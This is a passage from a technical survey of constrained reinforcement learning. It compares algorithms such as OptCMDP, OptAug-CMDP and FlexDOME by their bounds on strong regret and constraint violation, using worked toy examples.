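In general, Lu and colleagues need about ε^(−2) price updates. They solve the policy problem more accurately at each update, so update t takes about t² gradient evaluations, for a total of about ε^(−6). The proof covers several constraints but assumes that the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability, and the bound becomes much weaker if any of these probabilities is small. The assumption fails for a car that always starts at the top of the ramp. On simulated robot tasks, where the theory does not apply, the method performed about as well as established algorithms such as PPO-Lag.

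*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, removes the assumption about starting states. It combines an entropy term with a penalty on large Lagrange multipliers, and varies the number n of policy updates per multiplier update. The method needs on the order of ε^(−(2 + 3/2^n)) steps, which is ε^(−3.5) for n = 1 and approaches ε^(−2) as n grows. This result requires the method to start with an accurate solution for the initial multiplier.

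| Result for a known model | Constraints | Steps for accuracy ε | Increase in steps from ε = 0.1 to 0.01 | Notable assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, entropy | One | ε^(−6) | 10^6-fold | Some policy is strictly safe |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | One | log²(1/ε) | 4-fold | Any state can be the start; optimal visit frequencies are unique |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | ε^(−10) | 10^10-fold | Some policy is strictly safe |
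| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Several | ε^(−6) | 10^6-fold | Any state can be the start |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price update | Several | ε^(−3.5) | About 3,200-fold | Accurate initial policy |

Lu and colleagues say that Ding and colleagues' entropy method also assumes coverage of all starting states, but the theorem for that method requires only a strictly safe policy.

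### Preset accuracy or a bound at every episode

Most of these theorems require fixing ε first, then setting the step size and the strength of the added terms to match. The policy then becomes ε-good, but it need not improve further, because the added terms shift the solution. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, the entropy method converges to taking the risky action with probability 0.596, which leaves a permanent gap of almost 0.1.

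In a real run, a preset accuracy limits the strong violation less tightly than a bound that shrinks with every episode. Suppose a learner needs ε^(−6) episodes to become ε-good and stays so afterwards. Then

V⁺(K) ≤ H·ε^(−6) + ε·K.

For fixed ε, the last term grows in proportion to K. A designer who knows K in advance can choose ε = K^(−1/7), which makes the bound of order K^(6/7), or about 139,000 for a million episodes. If instead the error falls like k^(−1/6) in every episode k, the total is of order K^(5/6), or 100,000, and nobody has to know K. (Both figures ignore constants.)

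The distinction also explains a disagreement about the method that Müller and colleagues propose for unknown environments. Zuo and colleagues credit it with last-iterate convergence, while Kitamura and colleagues do not. The method's settings depend on K, so a longer planned run ends with a more accurate policy. But if the learner continues past K with the same settings, the policy need not converge to an optimal one. Müller and colleagues define last-iterate convergence as errors that vanish as k grows, but their theorem for known models also fixes ε before k grows.

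### What a known model leaves out

With a known model, a computer can calculate the expected reward and cost of any policy without running it. Safety during learning is then not an issue, even though some iterates of the augmented Lagrangian method are unsafe, because only the final policy is deployed.

These methods are also much less necessary in small problems with a known model. A linear program finds an optimal policy directly, and averaging visit frequencies turns a mixture of policies into a single policy. Both become impractical with very many states. Kitamura and colleagues add that averaging policies is impractical in deep reinforcement learning, where a single network has to represent the result.

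In an unknown environment, by contrast, the iterates are real episodes. If each of the ε^(−6) steps in Ding and colleagues' bound were a trip down the ramp, an accuracy of 0.1 would take a million trips, ignoring constants, and the theorem would not limit the violation on the earlier trips. Estimation errors raise the number further. According to Tran and colleagues, the ε^(−10) steps that Müller and colleagues need with a known model become ε^(−14) episodes without one.

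## Solving the estimated constrained problem in every episode

If the model is known, a linear program can directly find an optimal policy that satisfies the constraints. This method has no Lagrange multiplier to adjust, so it avoids the oscillation that adjusting one can cause. In an unknown environment, a learner can estimate the model, solve the constrained problem for that estimate, play the resulting policy for one episode, and repeat with the new data. OptCMDP, one of the four algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analyse, works this way, and its strong regret and strong violation both grow like √K.

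### The optimistic program

OptCMDP plans optimistically, with separate estimates for every state, action and step. The margin of error on a reward or cost is √(L/n), where n is the number of visits and L is a logarithmic factor. Each transition probability has its own margin, which is narrower for transitions that almost always or almost never happen. All the transition models within these margins form the confidence set.

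The learner then jointly chooses a policy and a transition model from the confidence set to maximise the optimistic reward, subject to the optimistic cost being at most α. In effect, it plans with the most favourable dynamics that are consistent with the data.

The learner chooses the policy and the transition model together, and the problem is nonlinear in their probabilities because the two are multiplied. Efroni and colleagues make it linear by solving for z_h(s, a, s′), the probability that the learner is in state s at step h, takes action a and moves to s′. Reward and cost are linear in z, and each margin on a transition probability becomes a linear inequality. In the solution, the policy's probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share of the visits to the state.

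### Why each gap has its own bound

Let C̃_k be the expected cost of π_k in the optimistic model that the learner chose with it. The proof has four steps.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rewards, costs and transition probabilities lie within the margins in every episode.
2. In that case the program always has a solution. The best permitted policy, paired with the true transition model, has an optimistic cost no higher than its true cost, which is at most α.
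3. The chosen policy therefore meets the threshold in its own model, so C̃_k ≤ α.
4. The episode gap splits into two parts, g_k = [C(π_k) − C̃_k] + [C̃_k − α]. The second part is at most zero, so max(0, g_k) ≤ |C(π_k) − C̃_k|.

The right-hand side of the last inequality is a nonnegative estimation error. An overcautious episode adds nothing to the strong violation and can't lower the bound for any other episode, so errors cannot cancel. In a primal-dual method, C̃_k − α is positive in some episodes and negative in others, and the multiplier update controls only its sum over episodes.

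The difference C(π_k) − C̃_k can be negative, because the planner may pick a transition model that raises both reward and cost. Efroni and colleagues state that it is non-negative, but their proof still holds because their lemma on estimation errors bounds the sum of the absolute values of these differences.

The same argument covers reward, because the optimistic reward of the chosen policy is at least R_opt.

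The error in one episode is at most the expected sum of the margins along the path the policy actually takes. The n-th visit to a state-action pair contributes about 1/√n, so n visits contribute about 2√n. At each step of the episode, the K visits are spread over SA state-action pairs and contribute at most 2√(SAK), or 2H√(SAK) over all H steps. An error in a transition probability can affect the cost of all remaining steps, which multiplies the bound by H√N, where N is the largest number of states that can follow any one state-action pair. The total error is of order √(NSAH⁴K).

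The published bound on both strong regret and strong violation is

Õ(√(SNH⁴K) + (√N + H)H²SA).

Its leading term lacks the factor A that the calculation produces. Müller and colleagues derive it again in their 2023 paper and obtain √(NSAH⁴K) + S²AH³. With 10 states that can all follow one another, 4 actions and 10 steps, this is 2,000√K + 400,000, which falls below the trivial bound HK after about 105,000 episodes. (The cruder form that Liu and colleagues quote needs 400,000.)

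The only assumption about the constraints is that some policy satisfies them. The learner doesn't have to know such a policy, and the Slater gap may be zero.

### Slightly unsafe almost all the time

In the two-action example, rewards and costs are not random, so the learner's averages are exact and only the margins affect its choice of policy. The optimistic cost of taking the risky action with probability p is p minus the average margin. After a short initial phase, the learner therefore sets p to 0.5 plus the average margin, so it approaches the coin flip from above, where the policy violates the constraint.

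The table shows the approximate strong violation with the margins that Efroni and colleagues prescribe for a failure probability of 10%. The last column repeats the figures for the primal-dual learner that circles the optimum.

| Episodes K | OptCMDP, costs unknown | Primal-dual loop, costs known |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 17,400 | 141,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 195,000 | 14,100,000 |

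The two are level after 10,000 episodes because OptCMDP's margins are still wide. After that, OptCMDP's advantage grows roughly tenfold with every hundredfold increase in K. Yet nearly all of its episodes are unsafe, and even the last of a million episodes exceeds the threshold by about 0.009. OptCMDP therefore suits a requirement that limits the total excess, but not one that limits the number of unsafe episodes, however slightly each exceeds the threshold.

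### A smaller program with a larger constant

Before every episode, OptCMDP solves a linear program with on the order of S²AH variables and as many constraints. S²AH is 4,000 in the toy problem above and would be 40 million with 1,000 states.

OptCMDP-bonus needs only about SAH variables, which is 400 and 40,000 in the same two cases. It plans with the average transition model instead of searching the confidence set. To stay optimistic, it subtracts a larger bonus from each cost. This bonus is the cost margin plus H times the sum of the transition margins.

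The leading term of the bound stays the same, but the constant term rises to S²AH⁴(NH + S), which is 440 million in the toy problem, so the bound falls below HK only after about 45 million episodes. The constant term rises because the large bonus can push the estimated total cost down to about −√S·H², or −316, although the true cost lies between 0 and 10.

In problems without constraints, the usual remedy is to cut off the estimates at zero at each step of backward induction. But backward induction does not solve the constrained problem, and it is unclear how to express the cut-off in a linear program. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can solve the constrained problem with the cut-off.

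### Replacing the linear program with a penalty

OptAug-CMDP, from the 2023 paper by Müller and colleagues, keeps the optimistic estimates but uses the augmented Lagrangian instead of a linear program. In each episode, the learner finds a policy and a plausible transition model that maximise the augmented Lagrangian to within an accuracy ε_k, using the current multiplier λ_k and penalty strength η_k. It then updates the multiplier, which for a single constraint becomes λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η_k(C̃_k − α)).

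The plan may exceed the threshold even in the model used to compute it, so step 3 of the earlier proof no longer holds. But the update of the Lagrange multiplier λ_k limits the excess to (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η_k. Müller and colleagues show that λ_k grows at most in proportion to k, and they let η_k grow like k^2.5. The excess in episode k is then of order k^(−1.5), so its sum over all episodes stays bounded. The corresponding shortfall in reward is of order k²/k^2.5 = k^(−0.5), which sums to order √K. Estimation errors contribute the same √(NSAH⁴K) as before, so strong regret and strong violation are both Õ(√K).

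The bound on the Lagrange multiplier requires a strictly safe policy whose margin the designer knows or can bound from below. This policy must also be strictly safe in every model the learner plans with. Optimistic costs help, but the planner chooses the transition model to suit π_k, and the known policy can look unsafe in that model. The learner therefore starts by repeating the known policy until its estimates are accurate enough. In the toy problem, where the margin is 1, keeping half of it in the estimated models takes about 16 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. These episodes are all safe, but each can add up to H to the regret.

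A designer with this knowledge could demand more, since the first method of Liu and colleagues then keeps every episode within the threshold. OptAug-CMDP becomes optimistic about costs after its initial phase and can then violate the constraint, so calling it "provably safe" during exploration is too generous. Its main value is theoretical, since it shows that a method based on multipliers can have strong √K bounds, which partly answers the question Efroni and colleagues had left open.

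The penalty approach does not save computation either, at least according to its own guarantee. The learner solves each penalty problem with the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation, solves that by backward induction and moves part of the way toward the solution. The number of repetitions is proportional to η_k/ε_k, which grows like k^5 with the prescribed settings. For the toy problem, the formula gives about 10^14 backward inductions in the first episode after the initial phase and 10^23 in the hundredth. These are worst-case figures, and a real run could stop much earlier, but the linear program that this approach replaces has only 4,000 variables.

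### Large state spaces

None of these methods can handle a continuous state space, because they keep a separate entry for every state. *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) studies strong violation with an algorithm that doesn't estimate a transition model or need a simulator. It applies to linear CMDPs, in which the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state and action. Strong violation and regret are both Õ(√(d³H⁴K)), which does not depend on the number of states, which can be infinite. With 10 features and 10 steps, the bound is about 3,200√K.

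Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, drop the assumption that the features are known. Their learner fits the features to the data and then searches for a suitable price within each episode, instead of adjusting it once afterwards:

1. Starting from a price of zero, it computes an optimistic plan for the current price and softens it, so that actions with nearly equal scores get similar probabilities.
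2. It tests the softened policy with a pessimistic estimate of its cost. If this estimate is at most the threshold, the search ends with that policy.
3. Otherwise it raises the price slightly and tries again, up to a cap of K^(1/4). If no policy passes, it uses the one at the cap.

The softening matters because, in the two-action example, an ordinary policy switches from always risky to always safe as the multiplier passes 1. A softened policy moves gradually through the probabilities in between, so the search can stop at a policy that takes the risky action slightly less than half the time. With high probability, every policy that passes the test is safe, and violations can occur only in episodes where no policy passes.

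The proof assumes a positive Slater gap, exact solutions to the fitting and planning problems, and a positive gap between the scores that the softening compares. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the two-action example, where the scores are equal exactly when the multiplier is correct.

The search is also slow. The prescribed step in the Lagrange multiplier is of order K^(−5/4), so an episode can require solving about K^(3/2) planning problems. For K = 10,000 episodes, that is a million per episode and ten billion over the run, ignoring constants and logarithms.

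The policies that the search returns have Õ(√K) strong violation and Õ(K^(3/4)) regret. But to achieve these rates, the learner has to collect data with uniformly random actions, which the bounds do not count. Zhou and colleagues also analyse policies that mix the returned policy with a shrinking share of random actions, and both bounds rise to Õ(K^(7/8)). For a million episodes, K^(7/8) is about 178,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. These bounds still do not count the full runs that bring the learner to the states where it collects data.

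### How much the scaling objection weighs

Efroni and colleagues themselves expect linear programs to be prohibitively expensive for large state spaces. The table compares the work that the alternatives require.

| Method | Prior knowledge or conditions | Work in episode k | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Some policy satisfies the constraints | Linear program, about S²AH variables | √K |
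| OptCMDP-bonus | Some policy satisfies the constraints | Linear program, about SAH variables | √K, with a much larger constant |
| OptAug-CMDP | Known strictly safe policy and its margin | About k^5 backward inductions, at worst | √K |
| Zhou and colleagues | Positive Slater gap and score gap | Up to about K^(3/2) planning problems | √K for returned policies, K^(7/8) for mixtures |

The objection about computation is weaker than it sounds for problems small enough to store in a table. In a problem with 4 actions, 10 steps and 1,000 states, any of which can follow any other, OptCMDP's leading term stays above HK for the first 400 million episodes. The primal-dual bounds contain the same estimation term, so an update that takes less computation does not reduce the data needed, and the bounds are uninformative over those episodes even with unlimited computation.

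The learner can also keep its policy until the number of visits to some state and action at some step has doubled, instead of solving a new program before every episode. The margins used to compute the old policy are then at most √2 times the current ones, so the sum of the errors grows by about the same factor. Each of the SAH counts can double only about log₂ K times. In the toy problem, a million episodes then require at most about 8,000 linear programs.

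The objection is much stronger for continuous states or neural networks, because a linear program with one variable per state and action no longer exists. The alternatives in the table don't easily remove this difficulty. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to incremental policy updates and reaches √K without solving a linear program in every episode. For large state spaces, *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* presents APMPO, a computationally efficient algorithm that uses compact features and needs no full model of the environment.

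## Damping the swings with regularisation and safety margins

Designers who train neural-network policies cannot use a linear program, so they usually keep the Lagrange multiplier and try to damp its swings. Ding and colleagues did this for known models by adding an entropy term and a quadratic term to the Lagrangian. Since 2024, several groups have extended the idea to unknown environments and proved bounds on strong violation. The added terms stop the swings but leave the learner slightly unsafe, so a safety margin is needed to remove the remaining violation.

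### A price that leaks

The regularised Lagrangian is the ordinary one plus τ·(entropy of π + λ²/2), where the designer chooses the strength τ > 0. The entropy of a policy is the expected sum of −log π(a | s) over the H steps of an episode. It is zero for a deterministic policy and reaches its maximum, H·log A, when the policy picks uniformly among the A actions at every step.

Müller and colleagues use these updates:

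π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp(η Q_k(s, a)),

λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ) λ_k + η g_k, cut off at 0 and at a cap λ_max.

The policy update looks the same as before, but Q_k now includes a bonus of −τ log π_k(a | s) at every step, which favours actions that the policy has almost stopped choosing. The only new part of the price update is the factor 1 − ητ. The standard price is a running total of past gaps, but this one also loses a fraction ητ of its value in every episode. Holding the price at some level λ therefore requires a gap of τλ in every episode to offset this loss.

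With τ = 0.1, the continuous version of the two-action example becomes

θ′ = 1 − λ − 0.1θ,

λ′ = p − 0.5 − 0.1λ,

where θ is again the log-odds of the risky action. Both rates are zero at p ≈ 0.596, as noted earlier, and λ ≈ 0.961. The lasting gap of 0.096 is 0.1 times this price.

A safety margin of 0.1 fixes this. If the learner aims for 0.4 instead of 0.5, the multiplier λ changes at the rate p − 0.4 − 0.1λ, and the resting point moves to the optimal solution, p = 0.5 and λ = 1. The margin offsets the decay term 0.1λ, so the multiplier stays at 1 without any real violation. A margin of 0.2 would be too large and leave the learner at p ≈ 0.404. The right margin here is τ times the optimal multiplier, which a designer rarely knows.

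A smaller τ reduces the lasting gap, but it also weakens the damping. Near the resting point, the swings shrink by a factor of e every 1/τ units of time, and each loop takes about 12.6 units.

| Strength τ | Lasting gap without a margin | Size of the swings after one more loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 99% |

### Why the swings shrink

The unregularised learner circles the optimum because the quantity E = (λ − 1)²/2 + log(1 + e^θ) − θ/2 never changes. With τ = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, the same calculation shows that E falls at the rate

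0.1·[(λ − 1)² + (p − 0.5)θ].

Neither term in the bracket can be negative, since θ is positive exactly when p is above 0.5. E therefore keeps falling until the learner reaches the coin-flip policy, p = 0.5.

Müller and colleagues use a general version of E, the potential Φ_k. Its first part measures how far the current action probabilities are from those of the regularised optimum. In each state and step, they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and weight it by how often the optimal policy visits that state. The second part is half the squared distance between the current prices and the optimal ones. In the example with the margin, Φ is E minus log 2.

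With a known model, the potential satisfies

Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) Φ_k + c·η²,

where c depends on the problem and on the cap. The last term comes from the outward drift of finite steps. The contraction outweighs it until Φ is of order η/τ.

When the potential Φ_k is small, the policy's reward and cost are close to those of the regularised optimum, differing by at most H^(3/2)·√(2Φ_k). Because of the square root, this bound shrinks more slowly than the potential. In a one-step problem (H = 1), Φ_k = 0.01 still allows the expected cost to be off by 0.14.

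### Strong bounds of order K^(13/14)

In an unknown environment, Müller and colleagues replace the true values with optimistic estimates. Their entropy estimates must be optimistic too, because errors in the transition probabilities also distort the entropy expected from later steps. In each episode, the learner evaluates its current policy once for every constraint and once for the combined objective, which takes no more computation than the standard primal-dual method. Their earlier augmented Lagrangian method had strong √K bounds but needed far more computation, so the 2024 method is the first efficient primal-dual method with sublinear strong bounds.

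Two inequalities produce the rate. The first limits the potential in episode k. Leaving out constants, it is at most

(1 − ητ)^k·Φ_1 + λ_max²·η/τ + η·λ_max·√k.

The √k appears because the estimation errors of k episodes add up to about √k, and the λ_max because the price multiplies any error in a cost estimate. The second inequality limits the violation in episode k by

H^(3/2)·√(2Φ_k) + τ·λ_max + (H²/ρ + τH log A)/λ_max.

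The last two terms cover a case that the proof cannot rule out, in which a multiplier reaches its cap at the regularised optimum. Raising the cap shrinks the last term but increases the leak τλ_max.

Müller and colleagues set τ = K^(−1/7), η proportional to K^(−5/7) and λ_max proportional to K^(1/14). The potential starts at no more than about λ_max², which gives the following totals.

| Source of error | Size in one episode | Total over K episodes |
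|---|---|---|
| Distance from the optimum at the start | Up to K^(1/14), fading after about K^(6/7) episodes | K^(13/14) |
| Finite steps, λ_max·√(η/τ) | K^(−3/14) | K^(11/14) |
| Estimation, √(η·λ_max·√K) | K^(−1/14) | K^(13/14) |
| Leak, τ·λ_max | K^(−1/14) | K^(13/14) |
| Cap, 1/λ_max | K^(−1/14) | K^(13/14) |

Changing any one of the three settings makes at least one of the K^(13/14) rows worse, so these inequalities cannot give a smaller exponent. Müller and colleagues report the rate as K^0.93 and prove the same rate for strong regret.

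Even with all constants set to 1, the counting bound needs more than 10^14 episodes before it limits how many can violate the constraint by at least 0.1, and the real constants make that number much larger. Kitamura and colleagues list the factor in front of the strong regret bound as √S·A^(1/4)·H^(9/2)/ρ². With this factor, in the toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a Slater gap of 1, the regret bound falls below the trivial bound HK only after about 10^58 episodes.

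The prescribed settings would also help little in a run of ordinary length. For K = 1,000,000, they give τ ≈ 0.139, and in the two-action example the regularised learner settles at a gap of about 0.129, while the standard learner, which never stops swinging, has an average strong violation of 0.14 per episode. At K = 100,000,000, the lasting gap is still about 0.07. Müller and colleagues understandably chose other settings for their simulation.

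They also write that their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but this seems to conflict with their theorem, in which the step size is proportional to ρ and the cap to H/ρ. A designer could leave ρ out of the cap and rely on the cap growing with K, but if H/ρ is 10, K^(1/14) reaches that value only after 10^14 episodes.

### Settings that change during the run

Kitamura and colleagues shrink both settings during the run. Their algorithm, UOpt-RPGPD, uses η_k = (k + 3)^(−a) and τ_k = (k + 3)^(−b) in episode k, with exponents a and b between 0 and 1. The regularised optimum then moves towards the true one, and the learner follows it. The designer doesn't have to fix K in advance, and the learner keeps improving the longer it runs. The algorithm also uses the slowly growing exploration bonus that uniform-PAC bounds require.

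The uniform-PAC bound implies that strong regret and strong violation are both of order K^(6/7). With constants of 1, the bound on the number of episodes unsafe by more than 0.1 starts to have an effect after 10 million episodes. The factor multiplying K^(6/7) is √S·A^(2/7)·H⁴/ρ, so in the toy problem the regret and violation bounds drop below HK after roughly 5 × 10^25 episodes. This is far fewer than 10^58, but still too many for the bounds to help in planning a run. Kitamura and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards and costs and only has to learn the transition probabilities, but they expect no real difficulty in dropping this assumption.

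The Slater gap appears in their bound, but the algorithm's listed inputs are only a failure probability and the two exponents.

Neither method has a safety margin, so better proofs could improve their guarantees only so far. In the two-action example, the multiplier stays near 1 only if the policy violates the constraint by about τ_k in episode k, so the learner approaches the threshold from the unsafe side. For these violations to have a bounded sum, τ_k would have to shrink faster than 1/k. But then the damping, which acts at rate η_k·τ_k, would fade before the swings died out. Such a learner therefore can't have a bounded strong violation unless something other than real violations keeps the multiplier up.

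### A margin for every episode

Zuo and colleagues add a margin ε_k that shrinks during the run. In cost form, their method, FlexDOME, updates the price by

λ_{k+1} = (1 − η_k·τ_k) λ_k + η_k (Ĉ_k − α + ε_k), cut off at 0 and 4H/ρ,

where Ĉ_k is the estimated cost. The rest follows Müller and colleagues, with settings that change during the run. The method also works if the threshold itself is unknown and the learner sees only noisy readings of it.

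Margins that only cover the total error, as in Liu and colleagues' second method, are not enough under a strong measure. If a learner overshoots its target by 0.3 in odd-numbered episodes and hits it exactly in even-numbered ones, a constant margin of 0.2 covers the total error, but every odd-numbered episode still exceeds the threshold by 0.1. Preventing this requires a margin of at least 0.3 in those episodes.

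Zuo and colleagues therefore bound each episode separately. Once the margin is small enough for some policy to satisfy the tightened constraint comfortably, the violation in episode k is at most

max(0, H^(3/2)·√(2Φ_k) + (4H/ρ)·τ_k − ε_k).

They set η_k = k^(−5/6) and τ_k = k^(−1/6). The product of the two is 1/k, and the errors fall at these rates:

| Source of error | Size in episode k |
|---|---|
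| Distance from the optimum at the start | k^(−1/2) |
| Finite steps, √(η_k/τ_k) | k^(−1/3) |
| Estimation, √(η_k·√k) | k^(−1/6), times a logarithmic factor |
| Leak, τ_k·4H/ρ | k^(−1/6) |

A margin that shrinks like k^(−1/6), with the same logarithmic factor and a large enough constant, eventually exceeds the sum of the four errors. From then on, the bound on each episode's violation is zero. Only the earlier episodes contribute to the bound on strong violation, and their number does not depend on K, so the bound is Õ(1).

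The exponent 1/6 balances the two errors that shrink most slowly, the estimation error and the leak. If τ_k shrinks like k^(−b), then η_k cannot shrink much faster than k^(b−1), or the contraction stops. The estimation error is then of order k^(−(1/2−b)/2), which matches the leak's order of k^(−b) when b = 1/6.

The margin reduces reward. To meet a threshold tightened by ε_k, one can follow the best permitted policy with probability 1 − ε_k/ρ and the safest policy otherwise, which loses at most H·ε_k/ρ per episode. Since the terms k^(−1/6) add up to about 1.2·K^(5/6), the strong regret is Õ(K^(5/6)). Zuo and colleagues say that no other choice of rates within their framework reaches √K.

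### How large the constant is

The full formula for the margin is

ε_k = 3.6·√(H³·C_B)·k^(−1/6)·(log(4SAHk/δ))^(1/4),

where δ is the failure probability and C_B depends on the size of the problem and on 1/ρ. In the two-action example, C_B is about 419. With δ = 0.1, the margin in the first episode is about 107, although no policy can stay more than 0.5 below the threshold.

The proof limits the violation only after the margin has fallen to half the Slater gap. For every earlier episode, it allows the largest possible violation, H. This burn-in lasts about 2 × 10^17 episodes even in the two-action example, one of the smallest possible learning problems. Its length counts as a constant because it doesn't grow with K. Because of the sixth root, the margin halves only after 64 times as many episodes.

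A learner that actually used this margin would probably be safe but useless during the burn-in. No policy satisfies the tightened constraint, so the Lagrange multiplier jumps to its cap of 8 and stays there. With exact costs, the learner takes the safe action almost every time from the third episode on. It gives up nearly all of the 0.5 reward it could earn per episode, and its regret grows in proportion to K over any practical run length.

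The proof also seems to have a gap. Φ_k measures the distance to the regularised optimum of episode k, and that optimum moves whenever τ_k and ε_k change. The published recursion compares the policies of episodes k and k + 1 with the same optimum and then applies the result to every episode, without a term for the movement. In the two-action example, the missing term is of the same order as the contraction, k^(−4/3), so it would change the constants but not the rate. In larger problems the optimum could move faster, and the proof would need an extra step.

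### FlexDOME in simulation

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one constraint. Each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the safety score of each action is 1 minus its reward. The threshold is half the highest attainable safety score. In a second version, the learner must estimate the threshold from readings whose standard deviation is half the true value. Every algorithm in the comparison, including the standard primal-dual method and UOpt-RPGPD, ran for 80,000 episodes with five random seeds.

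When the learner had to estimate the threshold, only FlexDOME kept the violation near zero, and its strong violation curve stayed almost flat. The other two methods oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME was again the safest but had somewhat more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the regularisation brought back severe swings, so the margin does not work by itself. FlexDOME performed about the same whether it was given the true threshold or had to estimate it.

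The margin in these runs was 100,000 times smaller than the theory prescribes. In the last episode, the prescribed margin would be at least 4,800, in a problem where the total cost can't exceed 5, while the scaled margin is about 0.05. With the prescribed margin, the burn-in would take on the order of 10^27 episodes. Zuo and colleagues also divided the exploration bonus by 1,000. The theorem doesn't cover a margin this small, although they write that the experiments fully corroborate the theory. The runs do support the general design, a damped learner with a modest margin that shrinks.

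The margin's scale was chosen after a sensitivity analysis, in which larger margins lowered the violation and raised the regret. A designer without a simulator would cause real violations while running such a search. The comparison methods had no margin, so the results don't show whether the k^(−1/6) schedule is better than a small fixed margin.

The test problem is also easy in one respect. In cost form, each step's cost equals its reward, so if some policy can reach the threshold, a policy is optimal exactly when its expected cost equals the threshold. The learner only has to keep its expected cost at the threshold, without working out which rewards are worth their cost, which is the harder part of most constrained problems.

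### A fixed cap and large state spaces

The slow rate of Müller and colleagues comes largely from a cap on the prices that grows with K. In September 2026, Tran and colleagues showed that the cap doesn't have to grow. At the regularised optimum, the prices sum to at most H(1 + τ log A)/ρ, by the same argument that bounds the correct price. If the cap is 2H(1 + log A)/ρ, no price can reach it. The gap on each constraint with a positive price must then be exactly τ times that price, since otherwise the price would still be moving. This is the leak from the two-action example, where 0.096 = 0.1 × 0.961. The 1/λ_max term disappears from the violation bound, and the leak is of order τ.

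For a last policy that is within ε of optimal and exceeds the threshold by at most ε, τ can therefore be of order ε, whereas Müller and colleagues need it to be of order ε². The number of episodes needed falls from order ε^(−14) to ε^(−6). Going from an accuracy of 0.1 to 0.01 then multiplies that number by 10^6 instead of 10^14. Most of the gain comes from how Tran and colleagues treat the cap, since their analysis would give ε^(−12) with the older treatment.

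The same observation should help with strong violation, although Tran and colleagues don't pursue it. With a fixed cap, setting τ = K^(−1/8) and η = K^(−3/4) balances the sums that gave K^(13/14) and reduces the total to K^(7/8).

Their own theorem covers only the last policy. Its settings amount to τ of about K^(−1/6) and η of about K^(−5/6), the values that FlexDOME reaches at the end of a run of K episodes. With both fixed at these values, the initial error takes the whole run to fade, so the theorem does not limit violation during training. The theorem suits a designer who can train where violations do no harm.

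The ε^(−6) rate requires the learner to reuse data from all earlier episodes. If it evaluates each policy using only fresh data, it needs about ε^(−4) updates with ε^(−6) episodes each, or ε^(−10) episodes in total.

Tran and colleagues' comparison table lists FlexDOME at ε^(−6), although Zuo and colleagues state ε^(−4) in their theorem on last-iterate convergence. The table is right, because the proof of the ε^(−4) result, in an appendix, assumes a known model, which the theorem doesn't mention. In an unknown environment, FlexDOME's errors shrink like k^(−1/6), so reaching ε takes about ε^(−6) episodes. The new method therefore ties with FlexDOME in small problems. The table is more generous to Kitamura and colleagues, listed at ε^(−7), because a uniform-PAC bound limits how many bad episodes there are but not when they happen.

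The main advance is in large state spaces. The learner estimates future rewards and costs directly from its data, without a model of the transitions. In a linear CMDP, the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states, and an extension covers more general function classes. The constants are still very large. With 10 features, 10 steps, one constraint and a Slater gap of 1, an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 10^25 episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

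Large state spaces also create a storage problem. Every exponential-weights step adds another estimated function to the exponent, so after a million updates the exponent is a sum of a million functions. Tran and colleagues instead refit a compact policy after every update. Only differences between the scores of actions in the same state affect the probabilities, so the compact policy doesn't have to reproduce terms that all actions in a state share. The final accuracy depends on the cube root of any remaining fitting error. For an accuracy of 0.1 in the same 10-step problem, the fitting error has to be around 10^(−8), which is hard for a neural network to achieve.

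On a small synthetic problem, over 15,000 policy updates, the regularised method settled quickly while the unregularised one kept swinging. Tran and colleagues plot only single runs, but they found the same difference when they measured the fluctuations within each of 30 runs.

### Who has to know the Slater gap

| Method | Strong violation | Strong regret | Episodes until the last policy is within ε | Slater gap |
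|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | K^(13/14) | K^(13/14) | ε^(−14) | Needed for the step size and the cap |
| Kitamura and colleagues | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | No fixed time; at most about ε^(−7) bad episodes | Not among the listed inputs |
| Zuo and colleagues | Constant, up to logarithms | K^(5/6) | ε^(−6) | Needed for the cap and the margin |
| Tran and colleagues | No bound | No bound | ε^(−6) | Needed for the cap |

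Where a method needs the gap, an underestimate is safe but inefficient. It raises the cap on the multiplier and, in FlexDOME, the margin too. Halving the estimate increases that margin by up to 41%, and because of the sixth root, the burn-in takes up to eight times as long. An overestimate can put the cap below the correct multiplier, so the learner may keep violating the constraint however long it runs. FlexDOME has some protection because its cap is four times the highest value the correct multiplier can take.

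As Zuo and colleagues point out, their method doesn't need a known safe policy, but it does need a number that describes the safest policy. In an unknown environment, the most obvious way to get a trustworthy lower bound on that number is to measure the cost of a strictly safe policy. A designer who has such a policy can instead use the first method of Liu and colleagues, which keeps every episode within the threshold and has regret that grows like √K.

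## Penalising only the positive part of the violation

Regularisation and safety margins keep the ordinary Lagrangian and damp the swings it causes. A different remedy is to change the objective. The ordinary Lagrangian gives a policy below the threshold a credit of λ for each unit of slack, and this credit allows a safe episode to pay for an unsafe one. An exact penalty drops the credit and charges only for the excess:

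P(π) = R(π) − w·max(0, C(π) − α),

where w > 0 is the penalty weight.

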